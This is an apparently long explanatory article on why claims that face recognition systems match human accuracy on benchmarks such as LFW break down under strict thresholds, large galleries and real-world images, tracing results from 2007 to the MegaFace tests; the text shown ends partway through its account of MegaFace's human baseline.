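# How claims of human parity in AI benchmarks fall apart in deployment: the record of face recognition and its lessons for frontier models

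## What a claim of human parity says and how face recognition is measured

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images, either to check whether two images show the same person or to find one person in a database. In 2014 and 2015, several research teams reported that their software matched or beat people on the field's standard test. One system, from the Chinese company Megvii, scored 99.50%. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) described this result as "beyond human performance". The team then tried the system on a test that imitated a real identity check. When the system was set to wrongly accept only one in 100,000 pairs of images showing different people, it accepted 66% of the pairs showing the same person.

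Both figures are correct. They measure different things, and a reader who saw only the 99.50% had no way to guess the 66%.

### The five parts of a parity claim

A parity claim is a statement that a system performs a task at least as well as people do. It has five parts: the task, the people the system is compared with, the test material, the metric, and the setting to which the reader will apply the result.

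"Recognising faces" can mean comparing two photographs or picking one person out of a database of millions, which is much harder. The standard test, LFW, covers only pairs of photographs, according to *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of the test by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, a group that includes its curators.

Human scores can vary widely with how people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 questions about images to 20 AI models and to people under four viewing conditions. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Whether the other seven were "better than people" therefore depended on the viewing condition. Benchmark reports rarely give such details. Of the 101 that the team checked, 52 had no human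 score and only one mentioned a time limit. A human baseline has to include who was tested, what they saw and the rules they worked under, as well as their score.

The test material and the metric are easier to pin down, though a claim of parity can depend heavily on the choice of metric. A Microsoft group announced parity in translation in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The group defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores that human judges gave to machine and human translations of one test set. This definition is explicit, but it makes parity easier to reach on a small test, which is less likely than a large one to reveal a significant difference. The group also warned that parity on a given test set "does not automatically generalize to other domains or language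 pairs".

That warning concerns the setting. The builders of a benchmark can fix the task, the people, the material and the metric so that anyone can repeat the test, but readers must judge for themselves whether the score holds in another setting. A reader who assumes that a score on news photographs will hold at a passport gate is inferring something nobody has measured. Evaluation researchers call this issue external validity, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines as the extent to which results can stand in for a system's behaviour outside the test environment. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that even good evidence for a capability is not enough to extend a benchmark result to practical use. Still, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps,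 reports that deployers naturally take a good benchmark score as a sign of readiness for use.

### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system first detects the face in a photograph and crops the image around it. A neural network then converts the crop into a vector, a list of numbers also called a template or an embedding. A comparator computes a similarity score from two such vectors, and the system declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

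To build Megvii's system, Zhou and colleagues trained a ten-layer network to name the people in photographs of 10,000 individuals, most of them celebrities. The network's last layer produces those names, so it is useless for anyone outside the 10,000. After training, the team ignored that layer and used the numbers from the one beneath it. The reasoning, common to systems of this type, is that a network able to separate thousands of faces must encode whatever distinguishes one face from another. The team repeated this for four regions of the face (around the eyebrow, eye, nose tip and mouth corner), joined the results into a vector, and compressed it with a standard statistical method. They then measured the straight-line distance between the vectors of two photographs. A short distance counts as high similarity.

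The score has meaning only on the scale of the algorithm that produced it, and it is not a probability. *NIST Symposium*, a tutorial by Grother, Ngan and Watson from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One developer's algorithm returned 7438.78 and another's returned 0.38308, and both were strong matches. An older algorithm from a third company returned 0.562, which was a failure. The system's owner has to choose the threshold, which is a policy decision about how much inconvenience to genuine users is acceptable for a given level of protection against impostors.

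Errors can also start before any comparison. A system with a face detector and a quality check will reject some photographs, and an error rate for the comparator alone may leave out the people in them. A system without these checks accepts every photograph and so records no capture failures, but according to Grother and Ngan's tutorial, the bad photographs then reach the comparator and cause more missed matches.

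### Two errors and one threshold

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, means deciding whether two images show the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match; older papers call it the false positive rate or false accept rate. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system rejects. One minus the false non-match rate is the true match rate, which was 66% in Megvii's identity check.

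NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how to measure both error rates by running the algorithm on many pairs of faces. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. The two people in each different-person pair should share sex, age group and ethnicity. Otherwise the test includes many easy cases, such as an old man paired with a young woman, and the false match rate looks better than it is.

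A made-up example shows how the threshold affects both errors. A system scores 20 pairs of photographs from 0 to 100. The ten same-person pairs get 95, 91, 88, 84, 80, 76, 71, 66, 58 and 45. The ten different-person pairs get 72, 63, 55, 48, 41, 36, 30, 24, 17 and 9. With the threshold at 50, the system rejects one same-person pair (the 45) and accepts three different-person pairs (the 72, 63 and 55). Raising the threshold gives the following.

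| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 70 | 10% | 30% | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 75 | 0% | 40% | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. The setting in the top row would be useless to a bank because three strangers in ten get in, and the one in the bottom row would frustrate phone owners by often locking them out. The 80% also depends on the even split between genuine and false pairs, which hardly any real checkpoint has. If 99 of every 100 people at a gate are who they say they are, the same system is right about 90% of the time at a threshold of 50 and about 60% of the time at 75.

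This is why Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, told a reporter that nobody can state such an algorithm's accuracy as a single percentage, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Testers usually hold one error rate fixed and report the other. NIST does so in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In a typical FRTE result, reported in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, an Iris ID algorithm had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, which means it missed about one genuine pair in 93. It ranked 112th out of more than 350.

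LFW uses the older method. *A simple and effective postprocessing method for image classification* (2019) describes a test in which a system judges whether each pair of photographs shows the same person. There are 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, and the score is the share of right answers. Megvii's 99.50% means 30 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. With only 3,000 different-person pairs, a single false match is a rate of one in 3,000, so the test cannot show whether a system meets a limit of one false match in 100,000. The gap between 99.50% and 66% comes partly from different photographs and partly from a stricter measure.

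Some studies summarise performance over all thresholds. They plot the true match rate against the false match rate as the threshold varies and report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect system. AUC is the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair. In the example above, this happens in 92 of the 100 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.92. AUC suits comparisons with people because they can rate a few dozen pairs of faces in a sitting, but not the millions needed to measure a one-in-a-million error rate.

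The AUC is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds, though. Suppose the two strangers who scored 72 were lookalikes and scored 96 instead. The AUC falls slightly, to 0.86, and accuracy at a threshold of 60 does not change. But keeping every stranger out now requires a threshold above 96, which rejects all ten genuine pairs.

### Searching a database

Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches a database, the gallery, for the person shown in a single image, the probe. Learned-Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions. In a closed-set search, the person is certain to be in the gallery, and the system only has to pick the right entry. In an open-set search, the person may be absent, so the system must be able to report no match. Watch-list searches at stadiums and shops are open-set because most people who walk past are not on the list. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003)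 showed that open-set search is the general case and that verification is the same problem with only one person in the gallery.

The error that matters most to passers-by is a false alarm. Its measure is the false positive identification rate: the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. It grows with the gallery, because each further entry is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the arithmetic for a system that compares the probe with each of N entries in turn. The search stays clean only if every comparison falls below the threshold, and each does so with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. Hence

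FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Take a false match rate of one in 100,000, the level in Megvii's identity check. Against a gallery of 1,000 people, about 1% of searches for absent people raise a false alarm. Against 100,000 people the figure is 63%, and against a million it is practically every search. To get back to 1% with a million people, the owner needs a false match rate of about one in 100 million, and has to accept whatever that does to the missed matches.

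The formula does not hold for every product. According to NIST, most search algorithms work by one-to-one comparisons, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. Their false alarm rate can only be measured in a trial with a real gallery.

Many police searches use no threshold. The system returns the most similar faces in order, and an investigator looks through them. Such searches are naturally scored by how often the right person comes first, or among the first 50. This score doesn't count false alarms, because the system always returns somebody. Grother, Ngan and Watson suggest asking any vendor who advertises an algorithm as "99.5% accurate" whether the figure is a hit rate in a ranked list, and if so at what rank and in how big a database, or a true match rate, and if so at what false match rate. They also ask how likely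 an impostor is and what the consequences of each kind of error would be.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it processes in use. In face recognition, its three main forms are changes in the data, the population and the operating conditions.

A change in the data means that the pictures differ. Zhou and colleagues observed that faces collected from the web belong mostly to celebrities, "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful". Their identity check included pictures of the same person at different ages, which were rare in the web collection.

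A change in population means that the camera photographs different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for instance because the developer's training images included few people from one group. An average false match rate measured on one population may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Operating conditions are everything about how people run the system, including the camera, the lighting, the size of the gallery, the share of impostors and the staff who act on a match. They also include the threshold, even though moving it changes no data, because the deployer sets it, often at a different value from the one used for the benchmark score. These conditions can affect accuracy more than the algorithm does. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested complete systems on 575 volunteers in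 2022, about 97% of the errors came from the cameras and 3% from the matching algorithms, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

The categories overlap in practice. A camera that underexposes dark skin is an operating condition, but the missed matches it causes affect one part of the population. Megvii's identity check changed the photographs, the people and the threshold together, so its 66% result cannot show how much each change lowered performance.

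Separating them takes different kinds of test, and Grother, Ngan and Watson describe what each misses. Tests on stored images are cheap, repeatable and very large, but they leave out the camera's failures to capture a usable image and the person who reviews the match. Trials with volunteers in a mock-up of the real site include both, but time and money limit them to hundreds of people. Only a test in live operation measures performance in the actual setting, but the tester does not know who is an impostor and may never find out. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, as of 2023 no independent body ran live tests across a range of deployments and published the results.

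## How algorithms passed the human score, 2007 to 2015

### Students against seven algorithms

In the early 2000s, computer vision researchers and psychologists generally assumed that people matched faces better than software did, but hardly anybody had tested this. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues tested the assumption in 2007 in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans*. They used material from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US government competition in which developers ran their algorithms on a shared set of photographs and sent the similarity scores to NIST.

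The hardest part of the competition dealt with differences in lighting. Each pair consisted of a portrait taken in controlled light, much like a passport photograph, and a picture taken somewhere like a corridor. The 16,028 portraits and 8,014 other pictures made about 128 million possible pairs. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the median of the seven algorithms entered recognised 42% of the same-person pairs. In an easier part of the competition, where both pictures were taken in controlled light, the median was 91%.

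People could not rate all 128 million pairs by eye, so O'Toole and colleagues selected 240. They used only white faces and same-sex pairs, so that raters could not rule out a match by race or sex. They then scored the similarity of the pairs with a simple algorithm of a type dating from the early 1990s. Half of the 240 were "difficult", meaning same-person pairs that scored more than two standard deviations below the average or different-person pairs with unusually high scores. The other half were "easy", meaning same-person pairs with unusually high scores or different-person pairs with unusually low ones.

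The human score came from 49 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who took part for credit in a psychology course. They saw each pair of faces for two seconds and rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that both showed the same person. In similar tests, another group of 22 students with unlimited time did no better, and a group of 20 with half a second did clearly worse. The two-second limit therefore does not seem to have lowered the human score.

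On the difficult pairs, three of the seven algorithms were more accurate than the students and four were less accurate. On the easy pairs, six were more accurate than the students, and the seventh was more accurate only at low false match rates.

O'Toole and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously. The students were comparing strangers, which is the right test for a security guard, but people do best with faces they know well, which they recognise despite large changes in lighting and angle. The team suspected that the easy pairs were those where the two photographs were similar as images, a similarity computers had long been good at measuring. It had no firm explanation for the difficult pairs. Two of the three winning algorithms had used extra training pictures showing the same person several times, and may have learned from them how much a face varies with the light.

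The choice of pairs also limits the result. A set of extreme pairs does not resemble the people who pass through any checkpoint. The set is also far too small to show whether the students would have accepted a stranger as rarely as one time in 1,000, the rate at which the competition scored the algorithms. The finding is sound within those limits, but the paper's title is broader than its evidence, which shows that some algorithms had surpassed one group of students at matching strangers' faces across a change of lighting.

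### A test made from news photographs

LFW appeared in the same year. Learned-Miller and colleagues built it because collections like the Grand Challenge's were too orderly for their purpose. Those pictures came from arranged sessions in which each person smiled for one picture and kept a straight face for the next. The curators wanted existing pictures that nobody had taken for face recognition.

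They started with captioned news photographs that researchers at Berkeley had gathered from the web. They ran a standard face detector, Viola-Jones, on them and then manually removed false detections, duplicates and faces they could not name. This left 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, of whom 4,069 appear only once.

LFW contains only faces that the face detector used to build it could find. The detector works best on people looking towards the camera, and Learned-Miller and colleagues later noted that most LFW faces are within 20 degrees of a frontal view. The curators had pointed out from the start that the collection had few side views and few very dark or harshly lit scenes. *DeepFace*, a 2014 paper by Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook and Tel Aviv University that used LFW, described the people in it as about 75% male and as celebrities photographed mostly by professionals.

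The 6,000 test pairs come in ten equal batches, and a system's score is its average over the ten. For each different-person pair, the curators drew two people at random and then one picture of each. If three quarters of the people are men, about three in eight of these pairs show a man and a woman. The 240 pairs that the Texas students saw included no man-woman pairs. A later variant, Fine-grained LFW, replaced the different-person pairs with 3,000 pairs of lookalikes. Its creators, whom Learned-Miller and colleagues quote on the test's home page, judged almost all of the original different-person pairs quite easy to tell apart. Lookalikes matter in practice because an impostor who borrows a passport will look for one with a similar face.

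LFW's curators published the test answers for practical reasons, although they knew that a hidden test is safer because a developer who can try many versions of a program on the test will tend to report the one that happened to do best. They supplied a separate set of pairs for development and asked researchers to use the final 6,000 test pairs as sparingly as possible, ideally once. By the time of the curators' survey, more than 50 papers had reported improvements on LFW. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from repeated tries at the same pairs.

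### Ten workers per pair

The human score on LFW came from a side experiment. In 2009, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, by Kumar, Berg and colleagues at Columbia University, presented a program that compared faces by traits, such as a moustache or a round jaw, and by how much each feature resembled that of certain reference people. Its best version scored 85.29%, a record at the time. The curators later lowered this to 84.52% because the team had not counted as errors all the pairs in which its face detector failed. Nobody had yet published how well people did on the same pairs, so the team measured that too.

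The study followed the procedure of O'Toole and colleagues but recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Ten workers judged each of the 6,000 pairs and rated their confidence, and the team averaged their ratings. The team did this three times, each time with different parts of the pictures visible. That makes 180,000 judgments, although the paper reports 240,000.

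The workers scored 99.20% when they could see the whole pictures, getting 48 of the 6,000 pairs wrong. The team then blacked out nearly everything except the face, leaving at most some of the hair, ears and neck. The score dropped to 97.53%, or 148 wrong pairs. In the last round, the team blacked out the face instead, and the workers still scored 94.27%, with 344 wrong pairs.

Even without seeing the faces, the workers were wrong on only about one pair in 17. They could still see the hair and body, and whether a picture came from a match, an interview or a press conference. Some pairs had the same background. The 99.20% is therefore a score for matching news photographs, in which the face is one clue among several. Kumar and colleagues concluded that programs should ignore everything outside the face, since one that used the background might score well on LFW for reasons that would not apply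 elsewhere. No algorithm in the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues scored above 94.27%, the human score without faces, until 2013.

The 97.53% score is closer to a measure of face matching, and it became the standard for the first claims of parity. It is hard to say whether the score understates or overstates an ordinary person's accuracy.

Some features of the experiment put the workers at a disadvantage. The crop removed the hair, neck and surroundings that people use to recognise each other in daily life. The workers saw no training examples, whereas the program had learned from thousands of labelled pairs. The paper does not report how long the workers looked at the images or whether anyone checked that they were trying.

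The workers had presumably also seen many of these celebrities before, while LFW's rules forbid an algorithm to train on pictures of anyone in the test. Learned-Miller and colleagues call this an "unfair advantage", but note that researchers still widely cited the human results as a target.

Averaging probably also raised the score, which measures a panel of ten workers rather than one person. One worker's mistake can be cancelled out if the other nine get the pair right. If each worker were right on 80% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of ten, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right on 98%. The gain is smaller in practice because real workers tend to get the same hard pairs wrong, and later experiments have measured it. But Kumar and colleagues published no score for single workers, so the typical worker may have scored 97% or 90%.

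The details of the human baseline mattered little in 2009. The team wanted to know how much room the algorithms had to improve, and the best one was 12 points behind, so there was plenty of room on any reading of the human score. Five years later the gap had shrunk to a fraction of a point, and whether algorithms or humans were ahead depended on those details.

### DeepFace

Facebook's system, DeepFace, fits a generic three-dimensional head to a photograph and uses it to turn the face towards the viewer. A neural network with more than 120 million adjustable parameters then converts the result into a vector. Taigman and colleagues trained the network on 4.4 million social network photos of 4,030 people. DeepFace scored 97.25% on LFW, which they described as "closely approaching human-level performance".

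Other sources, including Meta's own web page for the paper, *DeepFace* (2014), give 97.35%. The two numbers come from different versions of the system. DeepFace combined the outputs of several networks, and according to Learned-Miller and colleagues, the higher score came after the team added four more networks, which differed only in their random starting values.

The paper's table of results includes a single human score, the 97.53% for cropped faces. DeepFace scored 0.28 percentage points lower. On 6,000 pairs, it made 165 errors and the workers made 148, a difference of 17. The later version made 11 more errors than the workers.

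With error counts of this size, two equally good judges could easily differ by 17 pairs by chance on a test of 6,000. Hassan and colleagues later defined parity in translation as the absence of a statistically significant difference. By that definition, DeepFace had already reached parity with the panel that saw cropped faces. It was still far from parity with the panel that saw whole pictures, making more than three times as many mistakes, 165 to 48.

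Taigman and colleagues warned that performance suffers considerably when a system trains on one kind of picture and is tested on another, and they observed that ordinary people's smartphone pictures vary more than LFW's. They also tested DeepFace on YouTube Faces, a set of video clips showing some of the same celebrities. A single network that had scored 97.0% on LFW scored 91.4% there, or 92.5% after about 100 wrong labels were corrected. The team rightly presented this as a success, because the best earlier system had managed 79.7%. Still, the error rate rose from 3.0% to 8.6% when the pictures changed from press photographs to video frames. The human score came only from LFW, so the comparison with people did not extend to the video clips.

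According to the paper's introduction, the gap between machines and human vision "serves as a buffer" against dealing with the social consequences of face recognition. This assumes that the gap on one benchmark is the same size as the gap in the world at large, which the paper's YouTube result gives reason to doubt.

### GaussianFace and the choice of baseline

In April 2014, two researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported a score of 98.52% on LFW in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014). They wrote in the abstract that a program had surpassed human-level performance on LFW for the first time.

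GaussianFace used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that adjusts the complexity of its model to the data, rather than a deep neural network. Its main idea was to learn from several different collections of pictures at once. Lu and Tang added four collections to the LFW pictures: laboratory portraits taken from many angles, a set that showed people at different ages, and two collections from the web. One component of the system scored 89.33% when trained on LFW pictures alone and 97.79% with all four collections added.

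GaussianFace's score of 98.52% means it got 89 pairs wrong. The workers got 148 wrong with cropped faces and 48 wrong with whole pictures. GaussianFace's result differs from both by too much to put down to chance. Neither the paper's title nor its abstract mentions that there were two human scores.

In the discussion at the end of the paper, Lu and Tang cite the 99.20% figure, remark that beating people in some specific scenarios is "really not that difficult", and concede that their own result "may only be symbolically significant". They argue that the experiment did not show people at their best, because the workers had to match cropped faces of unfamiliar people.

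That argument conflicts with the curators' view that the workers knew many of the faces, and no one tested which is right. LFW is full of famous people, which supports the curators' view. On the other hand, when the curators chose people for the same-person pairs, they gave each person an equal chance, regardless of how many pictures that person had. George W. Bush, who has the most pictures in the collection, was no more likely to be chosen than a minor official with two.

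### Above 99%

A series of networks called DeepID came within three pairs of the remaining human score, then passed it before the end of the year. The table converts the main scores into numbers of wrong answers. All the machine results except the first DeepFace score come from Learned-Miller and colleagues.

| Who or what judged the pairs | Year | Score | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
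| Workers, face blacked out | 2009 | 94.27% | 344 |
| DeepFace, first version | 2014 | 97.25% | 165 |
| DeepFace, four networks added | 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| Workers, face only | 2009 | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | 2014 | 99.15% | 51 |
| Workers, whole picture | 2009 | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | 2014 | 99.47% | 32 |
| FaceNet (Google) | 2015 | 99.63% | 22 |
| Tencent-BestImage | 2015 | 99.65% | 21 |

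DeepID2+ is the first entry to beat both human scores that involve a visible face. It worked from crops of the face, while the workers who scored 99.20% could also see the background. This result is much stronger than the one GaussianFace claimed in its title, because it holds against either human baseline. Megvii's 99.50% followed in 2015.

By then the test had little left to measure. Learned-Miller and colleagues examined the 22 pairs counted as FaceNet errors and found that five were mislabeled. One of the 17 real errors involved a picture of Nicole Kidman in the artificial nose she wore to play Virginia Woolf. Because of the five wrong labels, a system that judged every pair correctly would score about 99.9%. A higher score would suggest that the system had somehow been fitted to the test.

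The count of wrong labels has since grown. The LFW home page gives the number in the test set as six but lists seven. In each case, pictures of two different people are labeled as the same person. The curators have left the errors in place to keep new scores comparable with old ones. The workers' answers in 2009 were scored against the same labels, so a few of their 48 "mistakes" may have been correct too. A handful of pairs matters little compared with the 344 at the top of the table, but it is a sizeable part of the difference between the systems at the bottom, where 11 pairs separate DeepID2+ from Tencent's entry.

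Those systems also trained on very different amounts of data. The survey lists 260 million training images for FaceNet and about 290,000 for DeepID2+. Training data from outside the benchmark had already made scores hard to compare, so in May 2014 Learned-Miller and colleagues divided the results into six categories according to the data each system had used. Every machine score in the table belongs to the most permissive category, which allows any number of labelled faces from elsewhere as long as they do not show people in the test. A high score in that category may reflect a better method, more training images or both.

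The progress was still real. Lu and Tang trace LFW scores back to 60.02%, from a 1991 method, on a test where guessing gives 50%. That score means about 2,400 wrong pairs, compared with FaceNet's 22. Repeated use of a public test can raise scores slightly, but it can't plausibly explain a hundredfold drop in errors. DeepFace scored 95.92% on LFW without training on any of its pictures, and it more than halved the previous best error rate on YouTube Faces, so its ability did not depend entirely on LFW's pictures. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, dates the field's transformation to DeepFace and DeepID and credits the new methods with successful applications outside the laboratory.

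The parity claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. By 2015 the best programs made fewer mistakes than a panel of ten untrained online workers when judging whether two press photographs, mostly frontal, showed the same person. Half the pairs did, and the threshold for declaring a match was set for overall accuracy.

### The curators' warning

Companies as well as universities took an interest in LFW. The curators' list of results includes commercial systems from Megvii, Tencent, Baidu and several smaller firms. Some of these companies disclosed little about how their products worked, and a customer could easily mistake a score of 99% on a well-known academic test for certification of the product.

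On the LFW home page, Learned-Miller and colleagues now warn that they published the collection to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They note that it has very few children, no babies and hardly anyone over 80. Women make up a relatively small share, and many ethnic groups have few members in it or none. Poor lighting, extreme angles, covered faces and low resolution are all rare. A tester could in theory score women or a particular ethnic group separately, but the collection is too small to support firm conclusions about them. Learned-Miller and colleagues add that results on pairs of photographs are a poor guide to how well a system will search a database. For assessing products, they mention NIST's vendor tests, and they say that the understanding of how best to test face recognition for commercial use is changing rapidly.

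## Strict thresholds, large databases and poor images, 2015 to 2026

Megvii, one of the companies on the curators' list, had already tested its system on a task closer to what customers need. The January 2015 paper that announced its 99.50% accuracy on LFW also reports the identity check in which the true match rate fell to 66%.

### Megvii's identity check

Zhou and colleagues called this check Chinese ID. They collected the pictures offline instead of from the web, and everyone in them is Chinese. They wrote that a true match rate of 66%, at a false match rate of one in 100,000, did not meet the application's requirements and that the "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems".

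They blamed the training data, the strict threshold, and what they called cross factors: pose, covered faces and age.

The training data consisted of 5 million web pictures of about 20,000 people. LFW accuracy rose steadily as the team increased the number of randomly chosen people from 4,000 to 16,000. When the team instead added people in order of how many pictures each had, starting with the most photographed, accuracy peaked at 10,000 people and then fell because the remaining people had few pictures. The team therefore trained the final system on the 10,000 most photographed people. More pictures of this kind could raise the LFW score further while teaching the system little about ageing, because they rarely show it.

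The team observed that security customers care about the true match rate at a very low false match rate, which earlier benchmarks did not measure. Age, one of the cross factors, caused trouble in Chinese ID both when one person's pictures were taken years apart and when the system compared people of different ages.

All three explanations are plausible. The paper does not report a result for Chinese ID at a looser threshold, which would have shown how much of the fall came from the strict threshold alone.

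The team also showed people the cases the machine had failed and averaged ten independent judgments for each. The people solved 90% of these cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the machine was still far from human level in this setting.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The machine scores zero on its own failures by definition, so anyone who gets some of them right will look better. A full human score would also cover the pairs the machine got right, some of which people would have missed. The people also had the advantage of averaging and no limit on how often they could accept a stranger. At such a strict threshold, most of the machine's failures were probably rejected genuine pairs, and a judge who always answered "same person" would get all of those right. The 90% shows that the pictures usually contained enough information for people to match them, but not that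 people could do the whole job while accepting only one stranger in 100,000.

The same flaw is easier to see in a later experiment. In *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition*, Zhang (2023) took pairs of face images that a network called VGGFace had judged wrongly, 200 from each of two collections, and showed them to 20 people. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person, so guessing would give 50%. By majority vote, the group got 84% right on one collection and 57% on the other. VGGFace scored 0% on both because Zhang had chosen only pairs it got wrong. Zhang concludes that it is too optimistic to say deep learning surpasses people. If Zhang had instead chosen pairs that the people got wrong, the same method would have put VGGFace ahead.

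### What 3,000 pairs can prove

Megvii's customers could not have foreseen the problem from its LFW results, even if the system had made no mistakes on the benchmark. Suppose a system makes no false matches on LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs. If its actual false match rate is f and the pairs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^3000. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the value of f that makes this chance 5%, which is almost exactly 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%.

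This is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no errors. A perfect LFW score is therefore compatible with a false match rate of one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate that Megvii's identity check allowed. The table shows how often systems with different true rates would make no false matches across the 3,000 pairs.

| True false match rate | Chance of no false match in 3,000 pairs |
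|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

The last two systems differ tenfold in how often they admit a stranger, a difference that is hardly detectable on LFW. To support a claimed rate of one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 different-person pairs without an error, and a claimed rate of one in a million requires about 3 million.

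The usual LFW test uses 6,000 pairs of pictures, but the 13,233 pictures in the collection can form about 87 million. In 2014 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published BLUFR, a protocol that uses the whole collection, with about 47 million different-person pairs in each of ten trials. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2014) reports one network's results on both tests. On the usual test, the network scored 97.73%, just above the 97.53% scored by human workers who saw cropped faces. Under BLUFR, it correctly matched 80.26% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. In an open-set search, where the right person had to come first and only 1% of searches for absent people could raise a false alarm, it succeeded 28.90% of the time.

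The photographs still showed the same 5,749 people in the news, so a stricter measure alone turned a human-level score into one that Yi and colleagues considered far below what surveillance needs.

### The arithmetic of large galleries

A strict threshold matters even more when a system searches a database. If a system has Megvii's false match rate of one in 100,000 and searches a gallery of 100,000 faces, the gallery formula, 1 − (1 − f)^N, gives a false alarm in about 63% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery.

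The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so a high score against one stranger does not help predict the score against the next. Real searches violate this assumption because every comparison uses the same probe image. A blurred probe, or one showing a very common type of face, may score high against many strangers at once.

Suppose nine probes in ten never match a stranger and the tenth does so once in 10,000 comparisons. The average false match rate is still one in 100,000, but only about 10% of searches of the 100,000-person gallery raise a false alarm, instead of 63%, and each of those produces about ten false matches. The formula can therefore overstate how many people a system wrongly flags, and it does not show that the errors fall repeatedly on the same people.

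It can also err in the other direction, because testers often measure f on random pairs of strangers, while a gallery may contain people who resemble the probe far more closely. Patrick Grother of NIST described an extreme case in his talk *Face Recognition* (2026): in a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, some different-person scores are as high as same-person scores. These high scores come from twins, siblings and people whom the police have enrolled under two names. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3% of US births in 2022, so a national database will contain many of them. A threshold strict enough to separate every pair of identical twins would reject many genuine matches.

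### A million strangers

Researchers at the University of Washington ran the first large-scale public test of face search outside government collections. *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015) used a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr as distractors, meaning people in the gallery who are not the person sought. The probes came from 4,000 photographs of 80 people in a separate collection of celebrity pictures. Each search used one picture of a person as the probe and placed another picture of the same person among the distractors.

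The paper reports results for four algorithms, each of which first reproduced its LFW score. Google's FaceNet, which had scored 99.6% on LFW, put the right person first in 75% of searches with a million distractors. The paper reports a drop of 70% for most of the others, which had started with lower LFW scores: 70% and 89% for two academic baselines, and 93% for a commercial product.

Stronger competitors joined before the published version appeared in June 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms*, the accuracy of several top algorithms still fell from above 90% on small collections to below 60% on large ones, and some succeeded only 35% of the time. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, who led the project, told the magazine that the many scores above 95% on LFW gave the impression "that face recognition is solved and working perfectly".

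Verification rates hardly moved as the gallery grew, because a false match rate is a share of comparisons and stays the same however many there are. Miller and colleagues give 1% as the lower end of the false match rates that LFW scores imply for top algorithms. At that rate, a probe matches ten strangers in a gallery of 1,000 and 10,000 in a gallery of a million, and the right face has to outscore all of them to rank first.

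The kind of distractor mattered as well as the number. When the team kept only distractors who faced the camera directly, one algorithm's identification rate fell by about five points, although frontal pictures are supposed to be easier. FaceNet's rate did not change significantly. The most likely reason for the drop is that most of the probes were also frontal, so more of the distractors resembled them.

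#### People at the same task

MegaFace also has a human score, which is evidence against the idea that people cope with scale where machines fail. Nobody can sort 10,000 faces in a sitting, so the team divided the work among workers on Mechanical Turk. They chose the 50 most and 50 least popular celebrities from a set ranked by number of Google results, and paired a probe of each with 10,000 distractors and 99 other pictures of the same person. For one cent a page, workers looked at ten pairs and clicked on those that showed the same person. Three workers saw each pair, and it was kept if any of them clicked on it. In a second round, workers saw the probe with two of the remaining candidates and chose the better match. The experiment covered about 4 million pairs and cost $10,000.

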